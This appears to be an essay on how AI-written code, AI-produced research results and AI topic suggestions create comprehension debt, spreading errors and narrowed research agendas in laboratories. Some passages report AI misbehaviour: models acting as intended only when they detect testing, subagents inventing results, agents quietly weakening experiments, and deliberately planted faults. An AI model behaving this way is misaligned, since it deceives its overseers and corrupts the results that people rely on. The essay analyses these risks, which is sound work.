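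### Replacing code instead of understanding it

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is evidence for both sides of the argument. Anthropic acquired Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run its coding agent. Bun's developers had written most of it in the programming language Zig, and AI has since ported it to Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors.

The port left the maintainers with a very large codebase that no person had written. Developers who had learned over years where a certain fault was likely to be in the Zig version had to find the corresponding place in code organized around Rust's much stricter memory rules. By the arithmetic above, almost all of the new code began as comprehension debt.

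But the port also partly took the advice that was so expensive to follow in 1985, since it discarded the old code and kept the task. If an organization can replace a large program this cheaply, bad code alone is no longer a strong source of lock-in. A team that dislikes what its agents wrote last year can have newer agents rewrite it.

Bun was unusually well suited to this kind of port. The old version showed exactly what the new one had to do, and because Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript programs, the same tests can run on either version. The people who had designed Bun were still there, and because the port kept their design, much of their understanding of the program still applied. They might not know how a particular Rust function works, but they know what it is for and why Bun needs it.

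Scientific software often lacks these advantages, so it is a better guide to research organizations. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects from a report by OpenAI and academic partners. One project rebuilt STAR, a program that works out where short pieces of genetic sequence belong in a genome. Many laboratories depend on STAR, but nobody actively maintains its more than 20,000 lines of C and C++. The new Rust version agreed with the old one on 99.8% to 99.9% of test sequences from yeast. Another project combined 15 quality-control tools into one and cut the time for a large dataset from more than fifteen hours to fifteen minutes.

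In the STAR test, the two versions disagreed on one or two sequences in every thousand. A disagreement might mean that the new code has a mistake, that the rewrite removed an old fault, or that both answers are acceptable. Telling which requires someone who understands what the program should do with that sequence. According to The Decoder, the agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether the result was scientifically correct, and much of the work moved from writing code to checking it.

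An organization can get rid of code it doesn't understand by having agents rewrite it, provided somebody can say what the code is supposed to do. Otherwise, the agents can only copy the old program's behaviour, including faults that nobody recognizes.

### The comparison with compilers

Few programmers read the machine instructions a compiler produces, and nobody counts that as technical debt. If agents are the next kind of compiler, with English as the programming language, then a laboratory has no more reason to read an agent's code than to read machine instructions.

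Programmers can ignore a compiler's output because they keep and maintain the source code, which contains every decision they made and lets them regenerate the output at any time. The programming language's definition determines whether the compiler has translated a line correctly, regardless of what the programmer intended. Millions of people also use the same few compilers, so most serious faults are discovered.

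An instruction to an agent doesn't fully specify the program the agent will write. "Remove duplicate documents from the training data" doesn't settle how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates. The agent has to decide, and its decision is recorded only in the code. The same instruction may produce a different program tomorrow, and few people keep their instructions as carefully as they keep source code, so the code is the only complete record of what the organization is relying on. Even an agent that never made a programming error could choose a sensible threshold for duplicates that was wrong for the experiment.

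Compilers can't be fully trusted either. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could insert a back door into other programs and into new copies of itself, leaving no trace in any source code. One defence, which David Wheeler later worked out in detail, is to build the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler and check that the final results match. That check doesn't work for AI agents, because two models given the same instruction will write different programs even when neither inserts a back door. A laboratory can only compare how the programs behave on the cases it thinks to test.

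The analogy becomes more accurate as the instruction becomes more complete. It fits well when an agent ports a program, because the old program specifies nearly everything the new one must do, and when an agent sorts a list, because anyone can check the answer. It fits exploratory research least, because researchers often work out what they want while writing the code, and an agent that writes it for them makes some of those decisions.

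### If AI can always explain the code

Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This work would normally have taken two to three days. Nobody needed to understand the system beforehand. If AI can always do this, a laboratory could depend without trouble on millions of lines of code that nobody has read.

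Michels and colleagues find that nearly every serious coding tool works with several companies' models, and a rival's model can read a codebase that Claude wrote. So comprehension debt does little to lock an organization in to a particular model or supplier, as long as the organization is allowed to show its code to another company's model. It does make the organization dependent on AI in general, because people who can work on their own software only by asking a model about it always need some model.

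Code that nobody on staff understands makes a sudden exit harder than a planned one. An organization that plans to leave can have agents simplify the code, delete what is no longer in use and write explanations that people check while the agents are still available. If it loses access overnight, its staff have to make sense of everything from the code alone.

An organization that leaves because it no longer trusts its models is worse off than one that plans its exit for other reasons, because it also has grounds to doubt the models' explanations of its code. Selsam's main argument is that models increasingly notice when people are testing them, so they will seem to behave as intended even when they don't. If he is right, a model's explanation is least reliable for the code that most needs a trustworthy one. Asking a second copy of the same model doesn't help much, since it may share the first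 one's blind spots. A different company's model is a better check, although models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

People can test some of a model's explanations without understanding the whole program. If the explanation is that one setting causes a crash, an engineer can change the setting and see whether the crash stops. An explanation of why a dataset leaves out certain documents is harder to test, because nothing visibly breaks if it is false.

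OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI to review code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI does so because the volume of code soon exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly. They treat automated review as one of several safeguards and warn that faults in AI-written code may be accidental or intentional. Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement, but automated review would have missed the rest too.

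Automated review can also be expensive. Michels and colleagues report that three developers ran up a bill of $1.3 million in thirty days by having about a hundred agents check every change and discussion in their project. The developers defended the bill as a deliberate cost of how they worked.

### Tests, specifications and modules

Tests are the protection that takes the least effort, and they made the ports possible. A test runs part of a program and checks the result, so it records one thing the code must do, and that record remains after everyone who wrote the code has left. A large set of tests lets an organization replace code it does not understand, with or without AI.

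However, tests only cover what somebody thought of. Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example in which agents have written most of a tool that compares versions of a model and passes the best one to other teams. The tool's lead believes that it ignores runs that stop early, but it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a failed run could rank first. Colleagues had reviewed every change and all the automated tests had passed. The mistake emerges only when an auditor asks follow-up questions and has the team show him the line of code. If agents write both the program and the tests, the same wrong assumption can end up in both. People should therefore write at least the tests for the behaviour that matters most, and keep some of those tests where the agents can't see or change them.

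A specification states what a program should do and, ideally, why. People can maintain the specification and treat the code as replaceable, which makes the agent more like a compiler. For the duplicate filter, half a page could give the similarity threshold, the reason for it, and what the team would expect to see if the threshold were wrong. Writing this page is useful in itself because somebody has to understand the reasons to write them down. An agent can draft it, but if nobody argues with the draft, the laboratory only has one more document it hasn't read. Michels and colleagues list documentation that is hard to audit among the weaknesses of current models.

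Modular design reduces how much code people need to read. In 1972, the computer scientist David Parnas proposed dividing a program into modules that each hide a design decision behind a small interface, which lists the operations the rest of the program can use. If the 832,000 unread lines consisted of 5,000-line modules, each with a 200-line interface, there would be about 166 modules and some 33,000 lines of interface, which ten people could read in about eleven hours each. If a module failed, one person could read it in 17 hours, or the team could have it rewritten without changing the rest of the program.

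The calculation works only if the modules really are separate. A change to one can still slow down another or alter data that both use, and the Carnegie Mellon results suggest that agents make code more tangled unless someone prevents it. A laboratory could require a person to approve every change to an interface and let agents work more freely inside the modules. Pachocki made a similar distinction in March 2026.

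A laboratory could also match the amount of code it produces to the amount its staff can read. The team of ten would stop adding to its backlog if each member read for 13 hours and 20 minutes a week instead of eight, or if it cut its output by 40%, to 24,000 new lines a week. Few laboratories would accept either change for all their code, and they don't have to. Some of what Claude writes at Anthropic is exploratory tooling that would not otherwise exist, and a tool that people can throw away tomorrow creates no debt. But others can easily come to depend on such a tool, as the applications that Tang's team inherits show. A laboratory could require that a named person has read a program and can explain it before a second team starts using it, and delete all other programs after three months. Staff would then give priority to reading the code that most affects the laboratory's conclusions,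 such as the scripts used to filter data, score models and select which results to report.

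## Results that rest on earlier AI-generated results

A laboratory can rewrite a script it no longer trusts, but it may already have based later experiments on the script's results, or used them to choose training data or build a model. To withdraw the original finding properly, someone has to review everything that followed from it.

Suppose each result feeds two others, and each of those feeds two more. After r rounds, the number of later results that rest on the first is

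2 + 4 + … + 2ʳ = 2ʳ⁺¹ − 2,

which is 6 after two rounds and 62 after five. The latest round always supplies more than half of the total, so finding the flaw one round later at least doubles the work of correcting it.

When research is faster, more rounds are finished before anyone finds the flaw. If the flaw takes a year to find and each round takes six months, the flaw reaches 6 later results. If agents shorten a round to about ten weeks, five rounds fit into the same year and the flaw reaches 62 results. To keep it to 6, the laboratory would have to find the flaw in about 21 weeks.

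AI-generated results can build on one another through several rounds before a person sees any of them. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced false claims through the runs of agents that search for information and write reports. Later errors often built on earlier ones, and with the Gemini and OpenAI agents these chains tended to begin early in the run.

In real research, the number of dependent results doesn't keep doubling, because many results are never built on and others share the same sources. A result that rests on a flawed one can still be right, but the laboratory has to check it to know. If checking everything is a greater burden than living with the flaw, the laboratory will keep a finding that it would not adopt today, which is lock-in on the scale of a single finding.

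### From a wrong conclusion to a trained model

Suppose an agent tests whether adding a collection of worked problems to the training data improves a model's reasoning. The model's test scores rise only because the collection contains some of the test questions, but the agent concludes that the collection improves reasoning. Such leaks are easy to miss because, as *Tracing the Roots* (2026) explains, developers often build datasets from older ones without documenting the connection, and any test questions in the older datasets carry over.

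At this stage, correcting the result takes one new experiment. Once the team adds the collection to its training recipe and runs further experiments with that recipe, correcting the result means changing the recipe and repeating those experiments, which is tedious but still requires fairly few resources.

Once the laboratory has trained a model with the recipe, it can correct the model only by retraining it, because nobody can remove the collection from a finished model. Researchers are working on methods to make models forget particular training records. *OriginBlame* (2026), which describes a system for tracking the sources of training data, reports that memorized content could still be extracted after one such attempt because the model's knowledge extended beyond the individual records.

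If a flawed model writes code and generates training data for its successor, retraining the flawed model does not fix either. The laboratory also has to find the code and data, determine whether the flaw affected them, and possibly retrain the successor.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) finds good evidence in the public literature that AI-written material enters the scholarly record and that later AI systems reuse that record. But no one has publicly documented a particular AI-assisted paper entering a named later system and changing it. Such cases may be rare, or the records needed to find them may not exist.

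### What happens when science withdraws a finding

The best measurements of how far a bad result spreads come from medicine. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (BMJ, 2025), Xu, Fan and colleagues tracked 1,330 retracted randomized trials and found that 312 had contributed data to 847 systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question and often pool their results in meta-analyses. They reproduced 3,902 of these meta-analyses, then recalculated each without the retracted trials.

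The effect reversed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%, and changed in size by more than half in 15.7%. The team found 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents that drew on the 68 reviews with the most seriously altered results.

The results of most meta-analyses therefore held up without the retracted trials, but finding out which ones did took a large team, including sixty trained student volunteers who extracted the data. Retracted trials typically made up only about a sixth of the trials in a meta-analysis, and analyses with fewer trials were more likely to change. A training recipe based on one experiment has no other evidence to offset an error in that experiment.

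Half of the retractions came more than 21 months after publication. About 62% of the reviews appeared before the first retraction of a trial they included, so their authors could not have known about it. The figure was 74% in a smaller study of 50 reviews in leading medical journals, according to CRESS, a French research centre whose staff worked on the study. Labelling a bad result does nothing for people who have already used it, so someone has to find them and tell them.

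Labels also fail to reach many later readers. *Continued use of retracted papers* found that only 5.4% of 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a paper after its retraction acknowledged the retraction. *Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) classified 238 documents that cited retracted articles and found that the vast majority cited them approvingly. Some retracted papers have no clear label at all; *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found one on at least one public version of only 98 of 120 papers.

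Publicity makes researchers more likely to note a retraction when they cite a paper, but few experiments inside a laboratory will ever be as well known as Andrew Wakefield's notorious paper on vaccination and autism. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 71.7% of works citing that paper between 2011 and 2018 noted its full or earlier partial retraction.

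The percentages do not apply to AI-generated work. Journals retract only a small and unusual selection of papers, and 13% of the trials in the BMJ study came from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. A laboratory can also search its own files and alert all its staff on the same day, which no medical journal can do for its readers. However, a meta-analysis keeps its trials separate, so anyone with the data can drop one and recalculate, but no one can remove a single result from a trained model this way. People who use AI-generated work probably also rarely go back to check whether a source they have used is still valid.

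### How reliable AI-produced research is

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers from the original teams then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

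The agents did all the engineering, and the reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, but the conclusions were weaker. One agent was asked for a way to detect when the data a model receives has changed in character. It discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and eventually wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewer called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

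A mistaken claim that something cannot work is especially hard to correct. If colleagues believe it, they stop trying, so no later experiment exposes the mistake. This reviewer noticed the mistake because his team had spent months on the same question.

The study also found five cases in which a subagent (an agent working for the main one) invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft. When the agents reviewed the papers themselves, they raised many of the experts' criticisms but mostly graded the papers "Weak Reject", while the experts had no doubt that the papers should be rejected.

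Two papers are too few to estimate an error rate. The graders had their own answers to the questions and knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed in similar ways on a repeat of one task.

Other evaluations find more basic errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve AI-run experiments failed and four of seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. *ScientistOne* (2026) audited 75 AI-written papers and found that every system except the one built by the audit's developers produced some papers whose claims lacked proper support. *Beyond Execution* (2026) gave agents 30 reproduction tasks and found failures that a successful run can hide, such as stopping before finishing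 all the experiments or quietly weakening the experimental procedure.

By contrast, Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of their agents' output that they checked. Their agents worked mainly on theory, where a computer can verify some proofs step by step. Reliability evidently depends on the kind of research, so a laboratory needs to measure it on its own work.

### If AI also makes rechecking cheap

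Agents can repeat old experiments as well as run new ones. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an agent reworked 111 published papers in computational physics and came within 5% of the reported value for 75.8% of 571 numerical claims. If a laboratory could recheck 62 results overnight, a long chain of dependent results would be a much smaller problem.

Machine-learning papers seem harder to reproduce. *RECLAIM* (2026) asked agents to reproduce claims from 100 of them, and three of the agents succeeded with 27, 13 and 10 papers. None of those three used one of the year's strongest models, so better results are likely. But going from two rounds to five multiplies the number of results to check by about ten. Each check would have to cost a tenth as much to keep the total cost of checking the same, and this would not reduce the cost of retraining.

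As with code, a second copy of the same model may miss the same flaws as the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same flaws, 20% do.

Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed more often. Research involves much more than multiple-choice questions, but the finding is a reason not to assume that different models' errors are independent.

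Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%, still missing more than two fifths. The second model may simply have been a better reviewer, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair.

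Repeating an experiment gives a result that doesn't depend on the checker's opinion, but in the example of the leaked test questions, an exact repeat would produce the same high score and seem to confirm the conclusion. The checker has to change the part that might be wrong, for instance by writing new test questions, which an agent can do in minutes once somebody suspects a leak.

### Dependency records, replication and old versions

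A dependency record lists what each result used and what later used it. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), a model's record should include its data, settings and starting model, how the training ran, and the decisions behind releasing one version instead of another.

The same paper describes a case without one. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than a thousand confirmed instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion captioned images. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to those models, so nobody could identify the models automatically.

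Records also make checking more accurate. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues (2026) in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in AI-produced research. They were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% with files from the work itself. Records help more when they are organized. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors missed errors because the evidence in the logs was scattered across separate experiments.

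A laboratory has to start such records early, since *OriginBlame* cannot add them to datasets that already exist. Once the records exist, software can make some of the corrections. *EviGraph* (2026) describes research agents that link hypotheses, experiments and claims in a graph. When the agents find a weak item, they redo, in order, everything that depends on it. People still have to judge whether the new version is right.

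Replication before reuse means repeating an experiment before others build on it. Let c be the cost of replicating a result, p the chance that it is flawed and q the chance that replication reveals the flaw. If d later results would otherwise come to rest on it and each costs k to recheck, replication is worthwhile when

p × q × d × k > c.

With p = 10%, q = 80% and k equal to c, the laboratory should replicate any result that more than 12.5 others will depend on. Replication is worthwhile for a result with 62 dependents but not for one with 6, so faster research makes it worthwhile to replicate results that previously fell below the threshold. If the checker shares most of the original agent's blind spots and q is only 20%, the threshold rises to 50.

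If a trained model depends on a result that turns out to be wrong, correcting it includes retraining the model, which usually costs far more than one experiment. The best time to require replication is therefore just before a finding enters a training recipe. The replication should also be independent. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns of "replication laundering", in which one AI system cites another's claim and the repeated claim is later taken as confirmation of the original. A dependency record would show that both claims come from the same source.

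Some flaws will get through anyway, so the laboratory should keep earlier models together with their data and recipes. It can then return to an older model the same day, use it while retraining the new one, and generate replacement data with it. Going back becomes less attractive with each generation, because the laboratory gives up all the progress made since the older model. The laboratory also needs the dependency record to tell which versions predate the flaw.

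## How AI suggestions set the research agenda

With complete dependency records, a laboratory can trace every experiment that followed from a flawed result, but the records don't include experiments that nobody ran because an AI system had recommended something else.

Suppose a team asks an AI how to improve a model's reasoning, and the first suggestion is to train the model on artificial practice problems. The project takes ten weeks, four of which go into building a dataset and a set of tests. The next project on the same topic takes six weeks because the team can reuse both, while a first project on any other topic would still take ten. By then, two colleagues have built their reputations on this work, and the laboratory's files, which the AI searches before it makes new suggestions, are full of notes about practice problems.

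Suppose that another topic is better and would yield 1.3 units of value per project, compared with 1 for practice problems. The next project on practice problems yields 1/6, or 0.167 units a week, while a first project on the better topic yields 1.3/10, or 0.13. A team that looks only at its next project will therefore choose practice problems every time. The better topic has a higher average yield only if the team does at least three projects on it in a row, with an average of 0.177 units a week over the first three. A team that has to show results sooner than that is locked into practice problems.

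In path dependence, early choices, possibly accidental ones, affect which later choices are attractive. AI can start this process by proposing or ranking topics. It can also shift effort without proposing anything, if people move towards work that agents do quickly. Keeping AI out of planning meetings would stop only the proposals. An agent that can finish a coding experiment overnight but cannot grow a cell culture would still make coding experiments more attractive.

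### Why early choices persist

Mathematicians study this kind of process with an urn. It starts with one red and one blue ball, each standing for a research topic. Someone draws a ball at random, and its colour is the topic of the next project. The ball goes back into the urn with another of the same colour, which represents the data, tools and reputations that the project leaves behind. With R red and B blue balls, the chance that the next project is red is

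R / (R + B).

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. It rises to 3/4 after a second red draw and to 4/5 after a third. The probability that the first four projects are all on the same topic is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, or 40%, compared with 12.5% for four tosses of a fair coin all landing the same way.

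In the long run the red share settles at a value between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely. Chance in the early draws largely decides which one. With two red balls and one blue, the next draw moves the red share from 67% to either 75% or 50%. With 200 red and 100 blue, it moves the share by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Nothing pulls the share back towards an even split, even if the two topics are equally good.

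Reinforcement can also be stronger or weaker than proportional. If a topic's chance depends on the square of its number of balls, the chance of red is R²/(R² + B²), and a small lead matters much more than under proportional reinforcement.

| A topic's chance depends on | Chance of red after one red draw | First four projects on one topic | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 50% | 12.5% | Even split |
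| The square root of its balls | 59% | 25% | Even split |
| Its number of balls | 67% | 40% | Any split, mostly settled early |
| The square of its balls | 80% | 68% | One topic takes nearly everything |

In the last case, there is a 54% chance that whichever topic comes first gets every later project as well.

Nobody has measured which row of the table describes a research laboratory, but a ranked list of AI suggestions could push a laboratory towards the bottom. Suppose 60% of past work is on one topic and the rest is on another. If people choose topics in proportion to past work, the second topic still gets 40% of new projects. It gets none if the AI ranks topics by how much supporting material it finds and people always take the first suggestion.

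The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the classic account of such lock-in in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989). In his model, people arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Half of them prefer the first and half the second. If this preference is worth 5 units and each earlier adopter adds 1, people follow their own taste until chance arrivals put one technology more than 5 adopters ahead. From then on, everyone chooses the leader, including those who would otherwise prefer the other. The winning technology may serve people worse in the long run than the other would have.

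The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that this kind of harm should be rare, because anyone who knows of a better alternative can profit by organizing a switch. That is a good objection for products that people can compare, but researchers usually can't tell whether a neglected topic is better until they work on it.

### Effort moves to where AI works well

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave AI agents a scope but no scientific ideas. In five areas of optimization theory and physical science, the agents produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs. In a sixth area, they could only propose laboratory experiments, which remain untested. A department that judged the six areas by output would probably assign more people to the first five, even though the difference in output reflects what the agents can do rather than which questions matter.

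The largest study of this effect, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*), examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers had used AI. It identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

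Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a second model that turns each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers, found the centre c of each batch, and measured how far away the most distant paper was:

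knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the position of paper i. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers covered less ground in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on a popular problem without building on each other's results.

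Hao and colleagues examined why AI use clusters on certain topics. They found that it was related to the amount of available data and had almost no relation to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding. This fits the urn model well, because a project that produces data makes its topic more suitable for the next AI project. Individual scientists also have a reason to join in, since those who use AI do well even if science as a whole covers less ground.

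The evidence has several weaknesses. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. They found the same career advantage among scientists who started from similar positions, but ambitious people may still be quicker to adopt new tools. The measure of range depends on the single most distant paper in each batch. A language model may also place abstracts that mention neural networks close together even when their subjects differ. Most importantly, the 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers. It doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed, which would require AI papers to have replaced work on other topics.

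Most of the AI in the study was conventional machine learning, such as programs that classify images. Such tools can make a topic more attractive, but they don't recommend topics. The study therefore provides little evidence about language models that propose ideas.

### How varied AI-generated ideas are

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in language technology to write one research idea each and had a language model generate ideas on the same topics. Experts, including some of the writers, scored the ideas without knowing their source. They gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best, since 37 of the writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea around the top 43% of their past ideas.

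The AI model generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200, or 5%, remained after the researchers discarded any that were too similar to an earlier one. As the model generated more, a growing share of each new batch repeated earlier ideas.

The number 200 depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as duplicates. Si and colleagues counted them as duplicates if their similarity score was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) examines a related study of AI repetitiveness that used a threshold of 0.7. For 8 of 15 prompts, answers that expressed different ideas had an average similarity above that threshold, so a score can make varied answers look repetitive. But the paper also counts ideas directly and finds heavy repetition on some subjects. About 72% of answers about change expressed the same idea, compared with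 23% of answers about nature.

High novelty scores were also a poor guide to results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from a model. Reviewers then judged the finished projects. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, which erased the AI ideas' earlier lead. An organization that ranks proposals before testing them could therefore favour AI ideas for an advantage that disappears in practice.

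Two studies from 2026 compare AI ideas with published research on a much larger scale. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each of 11,683 papers. For each paper, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of these earlier works and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then classified every idea, including its own, by what kind of gap it addressed and how.

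Between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Chen and colleagues looked closely at two of the models and found that "integrate" was the main operation in 34% of the models' ideas and 2% of the human ones. People more often replaced one component that caused trouble. Giving two models summaries of the full papers did not make their ideas more like the human ones, and letting two models reason for longer increased the share of ideas that connected separate lines of work.

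These figures compare one model with thousands of research teams, so the teams are unsurprisingly more varied. But that can be the relevant comparison for an organization if fifty of its researchers used to bring their own ideas and now all ask the same model.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read the literature up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals, then compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026. They collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models in four areas of computer science. They measured variety by checking how much of each proposal, such as its problem or method, also appeared in similar proposals from the same group. On this measure, which runs from 0 to 100, human papers scored between 84 and 88.

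The most varied model in this test, K2 Horizon, scored between 38 and 66 when agents chose their own topics and between 77 and 83 when each agent was given one. In the area of automated research, agents running on another model worked on 36 kinds of task when they chose their own topics and 125 when they were given topics, compared with 200 in the human papers. Showing agents a map of the field, with the share of papers on each popular task and method, raised the number only from 36 to 39.

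Much of the narrowness therefore comes from letting the model choose the topic, which an organization can easily change. But where the assigned topics come from also matters. Zhong and colleagues allocated topics roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in earlier papers, with extra weight for recent years. A laboratory that did this every year would be following the urn model with proportional reinforcement, so early accidents would still shape its agenda.

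Greater variety is useful only if the unusual ideas are good. Eleven experienced reviewers judged 192 documents from the study without knowing which came from AI. On a 100-point scale for expected success, they rated AI proposals 20 points lower than human papers. The gap was 26 points for proposals with no counterpart among the human papers and 15 points for those with one. The unusual AI proposals therefore looked like weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. However, reviewers may have marked down unfamiliar ideas, and nobody carried out the proposals. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive, so the strongest current models might do better.

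### Whether AI narrows or widens the search

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett made the best-known case for concern in "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (2024). They warn of a monoculture of knowing, in which researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI and neglect others. They compare this to farming, where a single crop can be very productive but also very vulnerable to one disease. They also warn of a monoculture of knowers, in which people treat AI as an objective observer and lose the different perspectives that human researchers bring.

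In their account, a monoculture is hard to see from inside because it creates an illusion of exploratory breadth. Researchers who can test ten thousand hypotheses feel they are exploring everything, although all ten thousand may be of the kind their tools can test. Readers of a long list of AI suggestions can't tell from the list what kinds of ideas are missing.

Messeri and Crockett don't measure the effect they argue for, and science had monocultures long before language models, as researchers followed fashions, funders and famous professors. The best objection to their argument is that AI makes unfamiliar topics quicker to learn. In the earlier example, the team stayed with practice problems because a new topic needed four weeks of preparation. If agents cut that to half a week, the first project on the better topic takes 6.5 weeks and yields 0.2 units a week. Practice problems yield only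 0.167, so the team switches immediately.

AI tools can help researchers move to a new topic when the preparation consists of writing code, reading papers or reorganizing existing data. They help less when the topic needs new instruments or years of field observations. Hao and colleagues found that AI use follows available data, so these tools could make it easier to move between data-rich topics and leave data-poor ones further behind.

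In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) applies the idea of lock-in to science as a whole. He compares science to an algorithm that moves downhill in small steps and stops at the bottom of the nearest valley, although there may be a deeper one beyond the next ridge. He claims that no small change to the current framework would much reduce the cost function for explaining nature, but that a very different framework would. Habits of thought, mathematical notation, training and funding all make it harder to switch to such a framework.

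He thinks AI could make existing scientific methods harder to leave. If AI speeds up drug discovery or fluid simulation within those methods, scientists would lose more by abandoning them. He says the overwhelming majority of AI research for science works within existing methods, but he gives no count.

Mabrok himself makes much of the opposing case. A model's training data includes ideas that scientists abandoned as well as those they adopted, and the model has no career that depends on either. It could match forgotten methods with current problems far more systematically than a person could. His main example of such a match is human work. Haithem Taha and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, developed a new theory of how wings produce lift from a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics that the pioneers of aviation never applied to the problem. Taha studied the history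 of mechanics for years before he had the idea, and he published nothing from that study in the meantime.

This example also suggests that a neglected topic can be recovered. The principle had survived in print, so someone could return to it more than a century later. But science still lost the time in between and whatever others might have built on the theory.

The experiments only partly support Mabrok's hope. Chen and colleagues found that models tend to connect ideas, but the models they studied most closely usually combined fashionable technical concepts. Their task supplied closely related papers, so it could not show whether a model would find a useful connection between distant fields. Mabrok's claim that AI avoids the habits that limit people is also doubtful, since a model that learns from published research can learn which approaches researchers take seriously. His larger thesis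 is hard to test because nobody can compare current science with a better framework that no one has developed.

### How much AI laboratories let models decide

The public evidence suggests people at AI laboratories still choose the main research directions. OpenAI classified its coding agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it between January and August 2026. OpenAI says people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

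The measure could easily understate the agents' influence, because OpenAI counted tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A list of three proposed experiments might take 500 tokens, and the code to run them might take 500,000. The list would then make up about 0.1% of the output, even if it had determined all the work that followed.

OpenAI's experience also suggests how quickly research effort can move when the available tools change. In August 2026, new security rules restricted where its researchers could run Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the type of training OpenAI analysed, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Researchers evidently had other uses for it ready, so agendas can at least sometimes change within days.

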